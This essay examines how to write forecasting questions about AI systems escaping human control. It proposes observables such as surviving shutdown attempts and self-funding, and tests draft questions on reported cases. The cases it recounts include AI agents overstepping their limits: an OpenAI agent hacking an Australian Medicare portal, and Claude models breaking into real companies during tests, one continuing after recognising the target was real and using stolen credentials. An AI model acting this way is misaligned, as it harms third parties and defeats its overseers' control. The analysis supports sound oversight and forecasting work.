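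Li's test worked because the agents shared a known timer and nobody was trying to defeat the test. Neither condition would hold in a criminal operation. The other outward signs have similar weaknesses.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | Nobody is prompting the agent | A person can post on a timer |
| Orders from a central address | An operator | Another agent may send the orders |
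| Great skill, trivial aim | No person chose the aim | The visible aim may be a cover for another |
| Somebody collects the proceeds | An operator who profits | The agent may be paying people for services |
| A named account holder | A responsible person | The name may be stolen, or its owner may have stopped paying attention |

People have reasons to lie about whether a human was in charge. A criminal or a government could blame an attack on a rogue AI, and this excuse became more believable after July. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately, and a victim of such an attack might see the same kind of log that Hugging Face had. A company, on the other hand, might claim that an employee had approved an agent's actions rather than admit that nobody was supervising it.

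A person can also appear to be in charge without any deception. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Their interviewees said that people check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually lose track of what the agents have done. An organisation chart would still list a supervisor for such an agent, and that person might sincerely claim to direct it.

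An operator who sets a goal and then stays silent is harder still to detect. The agent receives no further orders, so its traffic and timing may be identical to those of an agent with no operator. The only difference is that somebody could stop it and has chosen not to. Investigators might discover this if they find the operator's records, or if the agent halts when the operator is arrested or loses access. If it keeps running, the person they caught either could not or would not stop it, and somebody else may still be able to.

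## New observables for forecasting questions about loss of control

Uncertainty about who is in charge also makes published forecasts hard to score. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a branch of the AI 2027 scenario, forecast about 100,000 rogue AI instances worldwide by November 2026. That month has passed, and nobody can say how far off the figure was, because no public instrument counts such instances.

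The scenario defines its 100,000 rogue AIs as "self-replicating AI systems operating without human oversight". About 70 per cent of them would earn money, mostly for the people or companies that deployed them, and 20 per cent would wage cyberwarfare with state resources. More than half would therefore be working for somebody, and they count as rogue only because nobody could control them any longer. A forecaster who also required that nobody benefit from the system or give it instructions would count far fewer in the same scenario. It is also unclear whether to count instances or servers. If one rented GPU server can run 200 instances, all 100,000 would fit on 500 servers.

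The scenario's other predictions are easier to check. It predicted that governments would set up teams within months to track and neutralise these systems. No government has announced a hunt for thousands of self-replicating AIs, so the scenario as a whole was clearly too early. But that is an overall judgement of a story, and a forecasting question needs something that a named party can look up.

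### Questions that forecasters have already asked

The most carefully worded question on AI replication is *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, which has a deadline of 2030. It resolves yes if credible sources report that an AI system "replicates itself onto 50 or more devices" without continued human control. At least one copy must have copied itself in turn, and at least 10 of the devices must belong to a different person or company from the rest. *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money market that resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, has stood at 82 per cent.

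These conditions exclude dormant copies and most laboratory networks. But they still count devices, so four AIs that each run on a group of 15 TV boxes would pass as 60 devices. The fine print also disqualifies a system that needed a signal from its operator to keep spreading. Someone would have to show that no such signal existed, which took OpenAI six days in the Hugging Face case, with access to the agents' transcripts.

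Another market, *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent*, counts only replication against the intent of the new machine's user, which excludes controlled demonstrations. One participant pointed out that the answer is ambiguous if a virus queries a model in the cloud, because the virus copies itself without copying the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by requiring "a complete, functional replica" on another machine. Under that definition, an agent that relies on a hosted model would not count as replicating, even if it spread to a thousand machines.

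Some questions measure something other than loss of control. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is about an ability that a laboratory can demonstrate without losing control. Its two forecasters had a median date of 5 November 2026, but Palisade's chain of copies arguably settled the question six months earlier, in May. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is about an AI that people shut down for seeking power. It came from a study of which questions experts found most informative about catastrophic risk, but it would resolve yes only if control had worked, so an AI that nobody managed to shut down would not count.

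Other questions depend on who makes a public statement. The market *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates, be able to "replicate and survive in the wild"?* would resolve yes if Amodei, who runs Anthropic, or any of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said publicly that models had met the condition. It could therefore resolve no because a company stayed silent. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) resolved no for the years before 2025. As its wording makes clear, that shows only that nobody had reported such a case.

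How a forecasting question resolves can also depend on the reading of a single word. *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* runs to 2045 and covers a "deployed" AI system that gains access without any human intending a major breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government system. The agent was internal rather than a public product, so readers could disagree about whether it was "deployed".

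### Seven candidate observables

An observable is a fact that a named party could check to help settle a question. The earlier measures suggest seven observables. The thresholds below are proposals, chosen so that someone could apply them to existing records.

| Observable | Who could verify it | Threshold | Likely false positive | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days running without an authorised operator | Cloud company or investigators with server logs | 30 days in a row | An agent that its company forgot | An account in the name of someone who has stopped paying attention |
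| Survival of a documented shutdown attempt | Whoever made the attempt | A copy still acting 30 days later | A careless attempt that skipped a known machine | A system that nobody has tried to stop |
| Return after removal | The party that removed it | Acting again after 7 days with no known copy | A person restarted it | A return with new weights and accounts that nobody connects to the old ones |
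| Computing power held | Cloud companies, from billing records | Equivalent of eight H100s for 30 days | A criminal's mining operation | A capable agent on a few servers |
| Share of its own costs it pays | Investigators with the wallet and the bills | At least 100 per cent over 90 days, without gifts | A hidden backer posing as customers | An agent that steals computing power |
| Number of independent providers | The providers, by comparing records | Three that would each have to act | An ordinary customer with backups | A system on hacked machines |
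| Finding that no human directed it | A named investigator with access to transcripts | A signed, published finding | An undirected agent that its owner could easily stop | A case where no investigator gets access |

An agent that has rented servers for 30 days has usually received a monthly bill, so somebody or something has paid to keep it running. A threshold shorter than 30 days would include a test accidentally left running over a weekend. A much longer one would help only if the logs still existed when someone checked them.

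Survival of a shutdown attempt is the closest of the seven to what people mean by loss of control, because an attempt tests whether anyone can stop the system. Liu and colleagues added a laboratory version in February 2026, in which a model can replicate while facing repeated threats of termination. Outside the laboratory, this observable yields data only if somebody tries to shut the system down. A system that robs banks will face repeated attempts, but one that writes blog posts and pays its bills may never face any. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect gaps in shutdown attempts in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. An organisation can reach all the agents in its own system, but no central authority has control over agents on public infrastructure. The definition of an attempt should therefore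 include joint action by several companies or police forces.

The threshold for computing power is deliberately high. At the prices Palisade gives for H100s, renting eight for 30 days would cost roughly $14,000 to $23,000, which is hard to spend by accident. The threshold wouldn't help assess the agent on three small servers, so it works best as supporting evidence, as do self-funding and the number of providers. A self-funding agent spread across three providers is harder to stop than one on a single corporate account, but a well-supervised business could have both features.

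Requiring several observables at once reduces false positives but quickly increases misses. Suppose a system really is uncontrolled, and investigators have an independent 50 per cent chance of verifying each of three observables. A question that required all three would resolve yes in only 12.5 per cent of such cases, while one that required at least two would do so in 50 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, since investigators who get one company's records will often get several facts at once, but question writers should still be wary of requiring many observables together.

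### Forecasting the disclosure as well as the event

All these observables reach a forecaster through somebody's decision to look and then to publish. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system runs out of control next year. If it happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone detects it, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that they publish before the question closes. The probability that the question correctly resolves yes is

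0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03

A forecast of 3 per cent would then be right for the question but would badly understate the chance of the event itself. Another forecaster might put the event at 3.3 per cent and the chance of timely disclosure at 90 per cent, and would also arrive at 3 per cent, even though the two disagree about the danger by a factor of three. Sites that host such questions could ask separately for the probability of the event and the probability of timely disclosure.

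With these numbers, a no would lower the probability that the event had happened only from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

Mistaken reports also make a yes less informative. If the question has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly resolving yes when nothing has happened, perhaps because of a misleading headline, this adds 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8 percentage points, and the correct forecast becomes 4.8 per cent. Because the event is rare, even this small error rate would make more than a third of the yes resolutions false.

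### The Medicare portal breach

The Australian case shows how long each stage can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept any access.

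| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
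| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of what it called billions of agent runs. It took at least four more weeks to tell the victim, Services Australia. It sent the message to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency read it for a day and a half. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

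A question about breaches of government systems by 30 June would have resolved no on 31 August, although OpenAI knew about this one by then. With a 90-day grace period after the deadline, it would have resolved yes four days before that period ended. Nobody could have confirmed from public documents when OpenAI learned of the breach until two months later.

Even the date of the breach depends on the source. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, dates it to 18 June. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in London and San Francisco. A forecasting question with a deadline should therefore specify a time zone.

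The breach is weaker evidence of lost control than the reaction to it suggests. Nobody appears to have told the agent to hack anything, but OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time if it had been watching, and the agent left nothing running afterward. Of the seven observables, only a named investigator's finding that no human directed the attack would apply, and the parliamentary documents are not such a finding.

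### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude had live access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

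Each of the three incidents involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs, it took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package that 15 systems ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.
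- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Mythos 5 also provides a small piece of evidence about getting money. To open an email account, it needed a phone number. It tried several ways of getting funds to buy one, and all of them failed. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number.

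Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything, so any forecasting question that relied on victims' reports would have missed both.

The first search also missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the AI agent the company used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The January case went undiscovered until August (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), and Anthropic published it on 9 September,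 at least 221 days after it happened. A forecasting question about events in January would have resolved without counting it, even with a grace period of six months, so a year is safer.

In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent). The rate in Anthropic's first review was roughly one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude could have got online, across many tests, while AISI's runs all came from one challenge. Forecasters who use an incident rate should check which runs the denominator includes.

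Investigators can also change their minds without any new event. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's own values and judgement), and saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed operational security but also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR agreed to investigate independently, and SecurityWeek reports that it would have broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. When a forecasting question relies on an investigator's finding, its writer should therefore specify whose finding counts and on what date, since a developer's first account of its own incident is likely to change.

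International databases can't yet settle forecasting questions on their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, but Anthropic disclosed the January case eight days later. An AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns on the page against reporting it as its official view. The monitor is useful for finding incidents, but a question should be resolved using the documents behind an entry.

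### What reporting laws would bring to light

Legal duties to report incidents could make detection and publication more likely, but only to a limited extent. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. If the Medicare breach qualified as serious and the five days began on 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 17 August. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether it covers an internal agent. The AI Office also has no duty to publish the reports.

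California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents probably fall outside these definitions. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary could resolve a question about whether California received any reports, but probably not one about a particular system. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

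These deadlines all start when the developer learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own logs. Ordinary cybersecurity laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, make the victim responsible for reporting, but the victims in Australia and in Anthropic's tests did not know they had anything to report.

Neither kind of law reaches an agent that runs an open-weight model on rented servers. No developer or victim would know about the agent, and these laws do not require the cloud company to look for customers that no person is directing.

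Most disclosures in 2026 were therefore voluntary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for OpenAI's staff to report safety problems internally. The six incidents were the first that the company published under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it had labelled "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Much of the rise in published incidents that autumn therefore reflects the new framework, and the number could fall again if OpenAI abandoned it.

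### Two draft questions

No single wording can avoid all these problems, but two questions with different weaknesses can cover more cases than either would alone. The first draft, the survival question, relies on evidence that outsiders can check: will an AI system survive a documented shutdown attempt between 1 January and 31 December 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time? It resolves yes if all of the following hold:

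1. The system includes an AI model that chooses its own actions, and it is not part of an experiment that its organisers can still end.
2. One or more parties entitled to stop the system tried to stop every copy they knew of, and recorded when.
3. At least 30 days later, but still in 2027, a copy from the same lineage was acting, and no person had restarted it.
4. A court, a police force, a government AI or cybersecurity body, or a company that hosted the system published these facts by 31 December 2028.

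The wording omits whether anybody directs the system, because that is the hardest fact to establish. It also sets no minimum number of copies, so one surviving copy is enough. As when judging a takedown, a copy with new weights still counts as the same system if an earlier copy installed them.

The panel question is whether at least four of five named experts will conclude that an AI system acted for at least seven consecutive days in 2027 while no person or organisation directed it or could reliably stop it. Experts would judge the facts that are hard to establish because they could read company records that never become public, but they would have to publish their reasons. The panel might consist of a malware researcher, a security engineer from a cloud company, an independent AI evaluator, an official from a government AI institute and a lawyer used to digital evidence. They and a substitute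 for each would be named in the question before forecasting opens. They would vote by 31 December 2028, and each would vote yes only if at least 90 per cent sure.

### Trying the questions on five cases

A question writer can find many faults in a draft question by testing it on past events as if they fell within its dates. Four of the cases below are real, and the last is the imagined agent that funds itself on three rented servers.

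| Case | Survival question | Panel question |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | No, only because it contained no AI model | No, for the same reason |
| Palisade's chain of copies | No, the researchers could end it | No, it lasted under three hours and the researchers could end it |
| Hugging Face incident | No, though a shorter threshold might change this | Experts could disagree |
| Anthropic's test incidents | No, no copy outlived an attempt to stop it | Almost certainly no |
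| Self-funding agent on three servers | No, unless somebody finds it and fails to stop it | Yes, if the evidence reaches the panel |

Conficker is a useful check because a good measure of lost control should register it. It meets every part of the survival question except the requirement for an AI model, since national campaigns tried to remove it and it kept running for years without its operators. A draft of the question that excluded Conficker for any other reason, such as its lack of a goal or an income, would need rewriting.

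The two drafts agree on Palisade's chain and Anthropic's tests. In both cases, people had set up the experiment and the model had nowhere else to run once it ended. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its first three incidents. A panel might find it harder to judge a test in which a model copied itself onto a stranger's computer, because the copy would keep running after the organisers ended the test. The survival question would then apply to that copy.

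The exact wording of the question matters most for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found one more version from the main model's family at least six days after it had shut the others down. With a threshold of five days instead of 30, that version might have counted as a survivor, provided it had been acting at the time. But OpenAI found it on its own servers and switched it off, which is weak evidence that the company had lost control. The 30-day threshold avoids this result, though it would also exclude a system that resisted several serious attempts to stop it over three weeks before someone succeeded.

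The panel would face a different difficulty with the same incident. The agents' undirected activity lasted longer than the required seven days, and OpenAI could have ended it but didn't know about it. Some experts would say that a company can't reliably stop what it doesn't know about, and others that a working off switch is enough. If each expert independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, at least four of the five would do so 34 per cent of the time, and a simple majority 68 per cent of the time. The votes wouldn't be independent, because the experts would read the same evidence and each other's arguments, but the voting rule would still matter a great deal. Forecasters would partly be forecasting the panel's decision, so they could reasonably ask to see the experts' views on the Hugging Face incident before the question opened.

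For the self-funding agent, the survival question adds another condition to the earlier calculation. After somebody detects the agent, they must also try to stop it and fail. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the chance of a yes falls from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent, even though the chance that the agent exists is still 10 per cent. Failure is unlikely because a cloud company that knows which account to close can normally close it. An agent could therefore run for a year with nobody in charge, and the question would still resolve to no if the agent lost its servers on the day it was discovered.

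The panel question could register that year if the cloud company showed the experts its records in confidence, which it may be willing to do even with records it would never publish. The company would still have to find the account, and the experts would have to be 90 per cent sure that no silent operator was controlling it. Payment records and server logs alone would rarely justify that much confidence. The agent's prompts and notes might, if investigators recovered them from the servers.

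The drafts would also resolve differently for a criminal's botnet that runs on an AI model. If police seized some of its servers and the rest kept running for 30 days under the criminal's direction, the survival question would resolve yes and the panel question no. The survival question could exclude such cases by requiring proof that nobody was directing the system, but resolving it would then require the transcripts and confidential records it was meant to avoid.

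The panel's other drawback is that it would need five experts who could be available for two years, keep companies' secrets and perhaps resist pressure from a company whose reputation depended on their votes. They might also receive no evidence. If that counted as a no, forecasters would again be predicting whether evidence would be disclosed, so the panel should be able to answer that it cannot tell. If it gave that answer, the site would cancel the question and return the forecasters' stakes. A no would then mean that the experts had seen enough evidence to rule the event out.
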